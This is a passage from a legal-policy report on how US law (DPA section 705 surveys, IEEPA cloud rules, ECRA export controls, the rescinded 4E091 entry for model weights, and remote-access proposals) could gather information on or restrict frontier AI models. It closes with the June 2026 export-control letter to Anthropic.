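Providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and certify each year that their checks were in order. They would also have had to tell the department when they knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The department would have published the technical conditions that defined such a model. IEEPA supports such reports because it lets the President demand records and sworn information about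 the transactions it allows him to regulate.

A developer may ignore a duty to register, but it can't easily hide a very large order for computing power from the company that fills it. The cloud proposal would therefore have helped the government find developers nobody has heard of, which section 705 surveys don't do. But it covered only foreign customers, so it would have missed American companies that rented the same machines and foreign companies that trained on their own hardware. Extending the rule to American customers would take it outside IEEPA.

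The department had not adopted the proposal when the Biden administration left office. Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to collect reports on training runs. But an order he had signed on 19 January 2021 still called for the identity checks. The proposal's current status is unclear.

BIS has since adopted a different kind of customer check under export-control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule scheduled to take effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips are going to an overseas data centre that sells more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or certain other places. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit is 12 million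 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export rules. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that limit.

To show that it had no such knowledge, an exporter is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. This gives BIS a paper trail about who is renting the chips. However, the licence requirement depends on the customer's home country and the amount of computing, not on whether anyone trains a model of a particular size.

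### Export-control records

ECRA, the statute behind the export rules, also allows the Commerce Department to require and inspect books, records and other information from anyone subject to the statute, and to subpoena documents and witnesses (50 U.S.C. 4820). The EAR require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. A wilful violation of ECRA carries far heavier penalties than those in section 705, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

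The department has these powers to enforce export controls. It can investigate whether a developer sent controlled weights abroad or showed controlled source code to a foreign employee, and might learn a great deal about the model in the process. It has much less reason to request information from a developer that exports nothing.

BIS could try to interpret the power broadly. Its regulations apply to nearly all items in the United States, so it could argue that unpublished weights on a server in Texas are subject to export law even if they never leave the building. That might justify questions about a suspected violation or a planned transfer. It would be a weak basis for asking every developer to describe its models, because the questions would be unrelated to enforcing an export rule.

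Licence exemptions are a more promising method. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts chips destined for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if they meet certain reporting requirements. BIS could do the same for model weights, if it controlled their export, by waiving the licence for developers that described their models. Many developers with foreign customers or staff might accept. A developer that did not export its model would not need the exemption, so it would have no reason to report.

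### How the powers compare

The table separates section 705 surveys, which BIS can use while the Act is in force, from the quarterly rule, which BIS proposed but did not adopt. The cloud column also describes a proposal.

| Requirement | Section 705 surveys | Section 705 under the 2024 proposal | IEEPA cloud proposal | ECRA information powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to come forward | No: BIS chooses whom to ask | Yes | Partly: providers report on foreign customers | Only in connection with exports |
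| Public threshold that includes domestic use | No public threshold; can reach domestic models | Yes: 10^26 operations | No: foreign customers only | No |
| Notice before deployment | Only if BIS asks in time | Usually, often before training | Often, if the provider knows about the training run | Only if an export needs a licence or report first |
| Set content | BIS chooses the questions | Partly: security and test results, but not necessarily size or data | Little: customer's identity and facts about the training run | Little: whatever bears on the export |
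| Confidentiality | Yes, in most cases | Yes, in most cases | Partly: general protections for business secrets | Largely |
| Penalties and ban on use | Small fine or prison; no ban | Same | Heavy penalties; could restrict foreign customers | Heavy penalties; no ban on domestic use |
| Continuing updates | No, unless BIS repeats the survey | Yes, quarterly | Yes, through yearly certificates and new reports | Only records of exports |

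The proposed section 705 rule comes closest to a register, but its enforcement is weak. The maximum fine is $10,000, which New York can charge a large developer for ten days of failing to file its disclosure statement. Prison might worry executives more, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal to report was wilful. Even after a conviction, BIS could not use section 705 to take the model off the market or stop a hospital from buying it.

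## When does US export-control law treat an AI model as a controlled item?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials request information about a model, but not stop its developer from transferring it. Export controls can stop a transfer, but in most cases only if an entry on the Commerce Control List describes the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published one entry for the weights of frontier models as a class. It issued the entry in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and removed it in November 2026.

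### The test, step by step

The first question is whether the model is "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS has jurisdiction over it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, that jurisdiction covers items of American origin, items exported from the United States, foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of American content, and some foreign-made items produced with American technology or equipment. A model trained in California is therefore covered wherever its weights go later, and one trained in Paris might be covered because of the chips its developer used.

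The next step is to classify the model as goods, software (programs) or technology (know-how), the three kinds of item that the EAR distinguish. Weights do not fit neatly into either of the last two, because a program loads them but engineers cannot read them as instructions. BIS classified them as technology under the code 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (software entries have a D). The classification matters for foreign staff because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software.

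The lawyer then looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the item. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues found only two entries with an obvious connection to AI models. One covered "neural computers", and the other covered software specially designed to train a type of image-recognition network to analyse maps and aerial images. A general-purpose chatbot that is good at reading satellite photographs would not meet the second description, because nobody designed it specially for that task. It would fall into the residual category, EAR99.

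The last factor in whether an export needs a licence is its destination. Each entry lists the reasons for the control, such as regional stability, and these determine which destinations require a licence. BIS also publishes a policy for judging applications, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial.

An EAR99 model, which no control-list entry describes, can still need a licence because of how it will be used. Bullock and colleagues describe "catch-all" controls that apply when an exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that an item will help someone make missiles, certain drones, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Americans also need permission to "support" such work, which includes performing any contract or service that they know may assist it. These rules depend on what the developer knows about its customer, so sending a very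 capable model to an apparently harmless customer would not trigger them.

### Why open-weight models fall outside

Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, technology or software is "published" once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website that anyone can visit is enough. Published material is generally not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in which case the later steps of the analysis are unnecessary.

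This exclusion is practical because a licence requirement would do little to keep a file from foreigners who can already download it. It also helps the government avoid free-speech challenges. Bullock and colleagues conclude that BIS generally cannot use the EAR to restrict the publication or export of free and open-source software.

Whether a model that its developer calls "open" qualifies depends on the licence terms, according to Mondaq. If the developer lets approved researchers download the weights but forbids them to pass on copies, it has restricted further dissemination, and the weights probably remain subject to the EAR.

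A register built on export law would miss models whose weights are posted publicly. A developer that emails its weights to one company in Brazil has made an export, but posting the same weights online for anyone to download takes them outside the rules, even though the developer can never recall them.

The encryption rules show that BIS can require publishers to notify it. Some published encryption source code stops being subject to the EAR only after the publisher emails the code's web address to BIS and the National Security Agency. Since 2021, this requirement has applied only to code that uses non-standard cryptography. The resulting register is very small, but it covers material that anyone can download. BIS has made no similar rule for model weights.

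### What the January 2025 entry covered

BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the framework dealt with chips, but it also created 4E091, a control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, 2025). According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, this would have been the first export control on model weights.

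The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure BIS had used in its proposed reporting rule four months earlier. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total. The entry did not necessarily cover the model's architecture or the code around it. BIS believed no existing model met the conditions, but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

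Three kinds of model were exempt:

- **Published models**, however much computation went into them.
- **Published models with modest further training.** A company could train a published model further and keep the result private. The exemption held if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- **Closed models behind the best published one.** The entry did not apply if a model's training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model.

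Under the last exemption, the threshold moved with the performance of the best published model. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), measured that performance by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", meaning the model's combined results on standard tests. The developer of a closed model had to compare its training computation with the amount needed to reach that level. It could make this judgement itself or ask BIS to confirm it.

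The exemption made sense because requiring a licence for a closed model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something equally good. But it also gave other companies some influence over American controls. The rule did not require the best published model to be American, so a Chinese laboratory that released a strong enough model could have freed several American closed models from the licence requirement.

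### Models trained abroad

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that had never been in the United States. Its "foreign direct product" rules already covered some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, and the framework extended this approach to model weights. If a data centre's main equipment included advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR, any weights it produced that met the description in 4E091 were also subject to the EAR.

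A Norwegian company that trained a closed model in Oslo with 5 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips would have needed a US license, or an exception, to send the weights to a customer in India. Compressing or fine-tuning the model first would not have removed this requirement, because the rule expressly covered modified versions.

This broad claim was the only part of the framework that could have stopped a developer from avoiding 4E091 by moving its training to another country. It depended on foreign developers continuing to use chips under American jurisdiction, so it would not have covered a model trained entirely on other hardware.

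### Who could have received the weights

Sending controlled weights to any foreign country would have required a licence, and whether BIS granted one would have depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. The framework listed the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters anywhere else, BIS would have presumed that it should refuse the application. The unlisted countries included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and China.

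An exception let companies headquartered in the listed places receive the weights without a licence and store them in other countries, except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. A company's headquarters could therefore matter more than where the weights were kept. A British company could keep them in a data centre in India, for example, but an Indian company could not readily obtain them for its London office.

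The exception had demanding security conditions. The data centre had to meet a standard comparable to the one for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the data centre needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

The framework also gave cloud providers a role in enforcement. A provider that helped a company based outside the listed places to train a model covered by 4E091 was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer about its duty to apply for one.

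### Four invented models

Suppose BIS had enforced the entry and a developer would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to match the best published model at the time.

| Model | Training | Controlled? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a closed model | 5 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Above both 10^26 and the 2 × 10^26 needed to match the best published model |
| Alder, after its developer posts the weights for anyone to copy | 5 × 10^26 operations | No | Published |
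| Birch, a private version of a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations | 1.5 × 10^25 further operations | No | Further training is below 10% of 2 × 10^26, which is 2 × 10^25 |
| Cedar, a closed model | 1.5 × 10^26 operations | No | Above 10^26, but below the 2 × 10^26 needed to match the best published model |

While Alder remained closed, its developer could have sent the weights, without applying for a licence, to a German carmaker with a secure data centre. BIS would probably have refused an application to send them to an Indian bank. If the developer had published Alder, the bank could have downloaded it. Publication would also have removed some competitors' closed models from the control entry. If matching Alder took 5 × 10^26 operations, the entry would no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer.

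Birch's owner would have exceeded the allowance and lost its exemption if it had trained the model with 5 × 10^25 further operations. The model's total of 2.5 × 10^26 operations would also have been too high for the exemption that protected Cedar.

However, on a literal reading, Cedar's status depended on the computation needed to match the best published model, not the computation that model's developer had actually used. If better algorithms had reduced the amount needed from 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^25, Cedar would have become a controlled item, although neither model had changed. Cedar's developer would have had to keep estimating how efficiently somebody else could train a model.

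### From non-enforcement to removal

The framework took effect at once, but BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it and a year to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. No developer had to comply with 4E091, so there is no evidence of how well its moving threshold would have worked.

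The entry remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the May press release was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The office decided that the promise not to enforce the framework was a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It declined to review the planned rescission because the department had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal the framework.

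BIS tried to replace the framework in February 2026 by sending a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review. It withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Formal repeal came with the interim rule on remote access to chips, which BIS published on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions the rule removed. BIS kept some of the framework's chip provisions, including worldwide jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips. BIS's announcement (2026) discusses only chips and servers, not weights.

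### Does any entry still cover weights?

No published entry now appears to cover the weights of frontier models as a class. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that the November rule rescinded the controls on model weights, and describes no replacement. A closed general-purpose model is therefore EAR99 unless a narrower entry describes it. Its developer can send the weights to most foreign companies without a licence, unless the recipient is barred, the use is forbidden, or BIS has imposed a licence requirement by individual letter.

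Some controls on training remain. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that trains models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Because this policy depends on the customer and its purposes, it can apply without a control-list entry for model weights. But it doesn't identify frontier models whose customers raise no such suspicion.

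### How the government could list models again

BIS could put weights back on the list without new legislation, much as it added them in January 2025. It also has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that no existing entry describes. A letter for the type of item replaces the "Y", so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

BIS can use the category only if it and the Defense and State Departments agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. Exporters then need a licence for every destination except Canada. A listing lasts one year, and BIS can normally extend it twice if the government has asked other countries to adopt the same control. A longer extension requires a special decision by the head of BIS.

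BIS already applied the category to AI in January 2020, when it restricted software that trains neural networks to analyse aerial images. Bullock and colleagues still listed that restriction in July 2024. The software was easy to describe because it had one purpose. For a general-purpose model, BIS would have to choose between a computation threshold and a test of dangerous capabilities, as the designers of a register would.

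A temporary listing would still be more transparent than an is-informed letter. It would apply to every exporter of the described item, and competitors, customers and Congress could read it. But it could not cover a published model, because published weights are not subject to the EAR.

Congress has considered giving BIS a more explicit power. Members of the House introduced the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act in May 2024. It would have amended ECRA to authorize controls on "covered artificial intelligence systems", defined largely by dangerous capabilities such as helping people make biological weapons. It would also have let the government require licences for Americans to work on such systems with foreigners, even if nobody exported an item. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority, but it lapsed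 when that Congress ended in January 2025.

BIS created 4E091 in the same month without the Act, so it evidently believed ECRA already allowed it to list closed weights. The Act would have made that authority harder to challenge and extended it to Americans' activities. It would not have created a register of models, since its purpose was also to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners.

### How a list entry compares with a register

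Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, it might have learned little about the models. If Alder's developer were based in California, it could have used the model throughout its American business and copied the weights to its own secure data centre in Ireland under a licence exception, all without filing anything about Alder. Companies that used the same exception for large shipments of chips had to send BIS a certificate from the recipient, but companies exporting weights did not.

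Under the entry, BIS would have received information mainly from developers that applied for a licence or asked it to confirm that their models were exempt. The developers most likely to get a licence often had no need to apply because they could use the exception.

| Requirement | A list entry like 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Duty to come forward | Only to obtain a licence for an export that no exception covers |
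| Public threshold that includes domestic use | Partly: 10^26 operations, but it moved with the best published model and did not cover domestic use |
| Notice before deployment | No: notice only before some transfers of weights abroad |
| Set content | Little: training computation mattered for classification, but there was no standard description of the model |
| Confidentiality | Largely, for licence applications |
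| Penalties and ban on use | Heavy penalties for unlicensed exports; no ban on domestic use |
| Continuing updates | No: a new version could need a new licence, but developers had no general duty to report changes |

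## Does letting a foreigner use a hosted model count as an export?

Most people who use a frontier model have only hosted access, so a control on weights alone does not affect them. If export law also covered hosted access, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a licence for almost any foreigner's use of a commercial model. Between 2009 and 2014 BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use computers and software remotely did not count as exporting either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though remote use of a model was different.

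### A Canadian in San Francisco

Suppose a Canadian engineer who lives in San Francisco on a work visa asks a model hosted on servers in Oregon to summarise a contract. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes two kinds of export that might be relevant. The first is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and the second is a "deemed export", which is a release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.

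Nothing has crossed the border here, so only a deemed export is possible. The engineer is a foreign person, but she would stop being one if she became a permanent resident. According to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, people with certain protected immigration statuses are also exempt.

The difficult question is whether the developer has released anything to the engineer. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when people exchange such information in speech or writing. The engineer has read a summary of a contract, but she has not seen the model's weights, its architecture or the code that runs it. It probably would be a release if the developer hired her to work directly with the weights.

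If a court found that her prompt had caused a release, the law would treat the release as an export to Canada, her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The developer still wouldn't normally need a licence, because no published entry covers general-purpose models. To stop her using the model, the government must therefore show both that access is an export and that some rule or letter requires a licence for it.

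### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS set out its view of remote computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about stated facts.

In January 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered companies that rented computing power to customers, who used it to run programs on their own data. BIS (2009) concluded that this service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. But sending a customer controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, could still be an export.

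The January 2011 opinion concerned a provider whose foreign IT staff could see controlled data that customers had stored. BIS decided that the provider was not the exporter of that data and did not need deemed-export licences for those employees, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

A hosted model most closely resembles the software considered in BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), which customers use online without downloading it. The opinion found "no export of software", even when foreign government users ran certain restricted encryption programs on an American server. BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain what it meant.

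Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised this approach as too literal. A foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on a remote server can do everything she could do with an installed copy, with only a slight delay. The criticism has some force, since export controls are meant to keep certain capabilities from certain foreigners, and remote access provides those capabilities. But the opinion gave companies a clear rule, and Latham & Watkins credit it with letting online software businesses grow without treating every customer interaction as a potential export.

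The opinions are useful evidence of what the regulations mean, but they are not conclusive. They answer narrow questions, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The EAR also state that nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. That wording does not quite cover an opinion that a service falls outside the rules, but it suggests that BIS does not regard its opinions as final on questions of its jurisdiction. All three opinions were still on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page at the end of May 2026, two weeks before the department took a different view.

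### The reading behind the June 2026 letter

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic required the company to get a licence before exporting two of its models or releasing them to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating remote access to a model as a release, a position the firm calls novel.

The department's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of what a model can do, the department could argue that access eventually gives away the technology.

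Harvard Law Review compares hosted models to conventional software to argue that ordinary use of a model should not count as a release just because somebody might distil it. Computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the readable source code that programmers wrote, yet the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

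The comparison with object code works well for the engineer in San Francisco, but less well if she moves to Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export. Even then, the department would have to show that the developer had sent her the model, and the developer has sent her only answers. Distillation requires many queries. It might justify a licence requirement for a rival laboratory that submits millions of prompts, but it does not show that one contract summary reveals how the model works.

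The rules on encryption support the same conclusion. A company may store unclassified technology on most foreign servers without exporting it if it encrypts the files to a set standard and keeps the key. A foreigner who can access the encrypted files has not received the technology, because she cannot read them. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot access the weights in any form.

A government lawyer might have a stronger argument under a provision that BIS added in December 2024. It applies the same controls to "software keys", which let someone use a program, as to the program itself. The password-like code a business uses to connect to a hosted model looks somewhat similar. But the provision mentions software and hardware, whereas BIS classified model weights as technology, and a key needs a licence only if the program does.

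Mayer Brown raise another problem with treating the model itself as controlled technology. The EAR define technology by the item it helps people develop, produce or use, and the letter identified no such item. The letter's stated grounds included a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an awkward basis for restricting a Canadian. The department may have had the narrower aim of controlling the models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Whether particular answers count as technology is a separate question, and the letter named the models rather than their answers.

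The Treasury Department has restricted some cloud services in its sanctions on Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers a wide range of foreign transactions. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) mainly covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so the Treasury's sanctions do not show that BIS can also restrict cloud services. BIS's older reading is the better reading of the current text.

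### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add "remote access" to the activities BIS may regulate under ECRA. The bill defines this as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

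The San Francisco engineer's use of the model would probably meet the definition, because she is a foreign person using a network to reach weights and chips in Oregon. The definition does not require anything to cross a border or any technology to be revealed. But she would not need a licence immediately after the Act passed. BIS would first have to issue rules specifying the items and users it wanted to control, and tell two congressional committees about its plans, though it would not need their approval.

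| Case | BIS's older reading | Reading behind the June 2026 letter | If the Act passed and BIS wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in San Francisco prompts a hosted model | No export | Deemed export to Canada | BIS could require a licence |
| The same engineer joins the developer and works with the weights | Probably a deemed export | Deemed export | Still probably a deemed export |
| She prompts the model from Toronto | No export of the model | Export or release | BIS could require a licence |
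| She downloads unpublished weights in Toronto | Export | Export | Export |
| An American citizen in San Francisco prompts the model | No export | No export | Not covered |

The bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked this power. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that foreign adversaries could train AI models on American chips remotely and that BIS had "no authority to require a license". Mayer Brown argue that the bill shows legislators think BIS needs new authority, whereas the June letter was written as if BIS already had it.

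This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. Legislators sometimes propose a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. BIS listed model weights in January 2025 even though Congress had just failed to pass a bill that would have authorized such controls more clearly. McCormick was also talking about renting chips, which is further from a transfer of technology than using a model is.

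The House has passed two versions of the Remote Access Security Act. It passed the first in September 2024, but that version stalled in the Senate. It passed the current one by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late November, Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, still described the bill as passed only by the House. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three she named. If it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

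### Controls on what Americans do

BIS can restrict Americans' support for weapons work, and for some military-intelligence work, even when nothing is exported (15 C.F.R. 744.6). It applied this rule to cloud computing in the same 2009 opinion that found the service itself to be outside the EAR. Providers could rent computers to foreigners without a licence unless they knew that doing so would directly assist, for example, a chemical weapons programme. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that it would.

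A developer of a hosted model would be in the same position. If it learned that the engineer was using its model to help a foreign government build a biological weapon, it would need a licence to keep serving her, whether or not her access was an export. Her Canadian nationality would not change this. For missiles, BIS told cloud companies to consider users' location rather than their nationality, because the rule applied to missile work in or by certain countries.

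The cloud companies that wrote to BIS in 2008 said they could not see what programs their customers ran. A company that hosts a model has to process its users' prompts, so it has a better chance of noticing a forbidden use. But the rule does not require the company to look for forbidden uses or to tell BIS about its models.

### Controls on the chips

BIS's November 2026 interim rule on remote access attaches the control to the hardware. It does not depend on whether using a model or renting a computer is an export, because the chips used have already been exported.

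BIS had used conditions of this kind before. By 2009 it had barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using computers exported under one licence exception, even over a network. It did not apply the condition to cloud services when nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a licence to sell certain chips to China required the recipient to screen its remote users.

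Whether the November rule requires a licence depends on how much computing power an overseas data centre provides to companies headquartered in Macau or 24 countries under American arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these places, which include China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

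The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. Its score is the same for 16-bit numbers, which it handles at half the speed. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of these chips.

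The unit measures capacity rather than work done. Running at full theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take just over two years to perform 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold for a frontier model. A Chinese company that wanted to train such a model in a few months would have to rent far more than the limit allows. A company with a large but ordinary computing business might have to as well.

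Dividing the work between buildings would not necessarily avoid the limit, which applies to "linked" data centres as a group, including sites that share resources over a network. A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers, though it would struggle to train one large model that way.

### What the chip rule reveals about training

Katten explains that the rule also covers customers outside the listed countries if they train models for a company based in one, take part in that training, or provide models to the company. Suppose a Turkish firm rents 2,000 H100s in Finland to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The chip supplier would need a licence if it knew about the arrangement, even though neither the tenant nor the data centre is Chinese. If "providing" a model includes hosted access, the rule could also apply to a chatbot that runs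 in Finland for Chinese businesses.

Suppliers therefore have to find out who uses the chips, and sometimes why, since BIS will otherwise presume that they know about a prohibited use. Katten advises data centres to ask customers what they will use the computers for, including model training, and to track how much computing power each group of related companies receives. These checks could reveal in detail who trains models abroad for Chinese companies, but much of that information would stay in the files of suppliers and data centres.

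BIS receives some of the information directly. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, so their applications should reveal large arrangements that BIS did not know about. Data centres that take on such customers later must also apply. Suppliers do not need a licence for chips that power only a commercial recommendation system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, but they must tell BIS who the customer is and how much computing power it gets.

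Suppliers that send chips to American-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must report monthly. The first reports were due on 1 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The reports might show BIS where American developers are building computing capacity overseas, but not which models they train with it.

Data centres in the United States are largely outside this system. BIS can regulate a change of customer abroad because the EAR define a change of user within a foreign country as a transfer, but they have no equivalent for a change within the United States. When a Chinese company rents chips in Texas, no chips are exported, and under the 2009 opinion the rental is not an export either. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap. Another bill, introduced in June 2026, would only allow cloud providers to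 report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### What these controls would contribute to a register

Under all of these controls, the government learns more about a model's users than about the model. Treating hosted access as an export would require developers to find out which of their customers were foreign persons, but not to describe their training data.

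| Requirement | Treating hosted access as an export | Controls on US persons | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to come forward | Only to obtain a licence for foreign users | Only to obtain a licence for known support of forbidden work | Partly: for some foreign customers and chip shipments |
| Public threshold that includes domestic use | No | No | No: public limit on computing capacity, but only for overseas data centres |
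| Notice before deployment | Only before foreign access that needs a licence | No | Sometimes, if training needs a licence |
| Set content | No standard description of the model | No | Little: customers and computing power |
| Confidentiality | Largely, for licence applications | Largely, for licence applications | Largely, for licence applications |
| Penalties and ban on use | Heavy penalties; no ban on use by Americans | Heavy penalties; ban only on support for forbidden work | Heavy penalties; no general ban on using a model |
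| Continuing updates | Only if a licence requires them | No | Partly: monthly reports on some shipments, and new licences when customers change |

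## What happened when the United States used an export-control letter on AI models?

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models worldwide, three days after launching them. It did so within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department that restricted the models under export-control law. No published rule restricted either model, and no court ever examined the letter's legal basis. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised officials early access to some future models.

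### How an is-informed letter works

Several of the EAR's controls on how exports are used give BIS the power to send these letters. BIS may send one when it thinks the risk of a forbidden use is too high, even if the item is EAR99 and could normally ship without a license.

Suppose BIS suspects that a laboratory in Shanghai is using an ordinary American sensor in missile research. It can write to the manufacturer, which must then stop shipping to the laboratory until it has a licence. A competitor that makes an equally good sensor and knows nothing about the missiles can keep selling to the laboratory until it gets a letter too.

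BIS has sent such letters "fairly regularly" to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government does not publish them, but they often come before public restrictions. For example, Nvidia received a letter in August 2022, and its competitors soon faced similar limits because BIS published general rules on advanced chips that October.

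A letter is quick partly because fewer departments have to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

### The order of 2 June

Ten days before it wrote to Anthropic, the government had chosen a voluntary approach to the same problem. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework for reviewing models before release.

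Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days (an earlier draft proposed 90) before releasing it to other trusted partners. It could also work with officials to choose those partners. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

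Officials may learn more from testing a working model than from a register entry, which is only the developer's description. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, and a developer may decline to take part. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

### The launch and the letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

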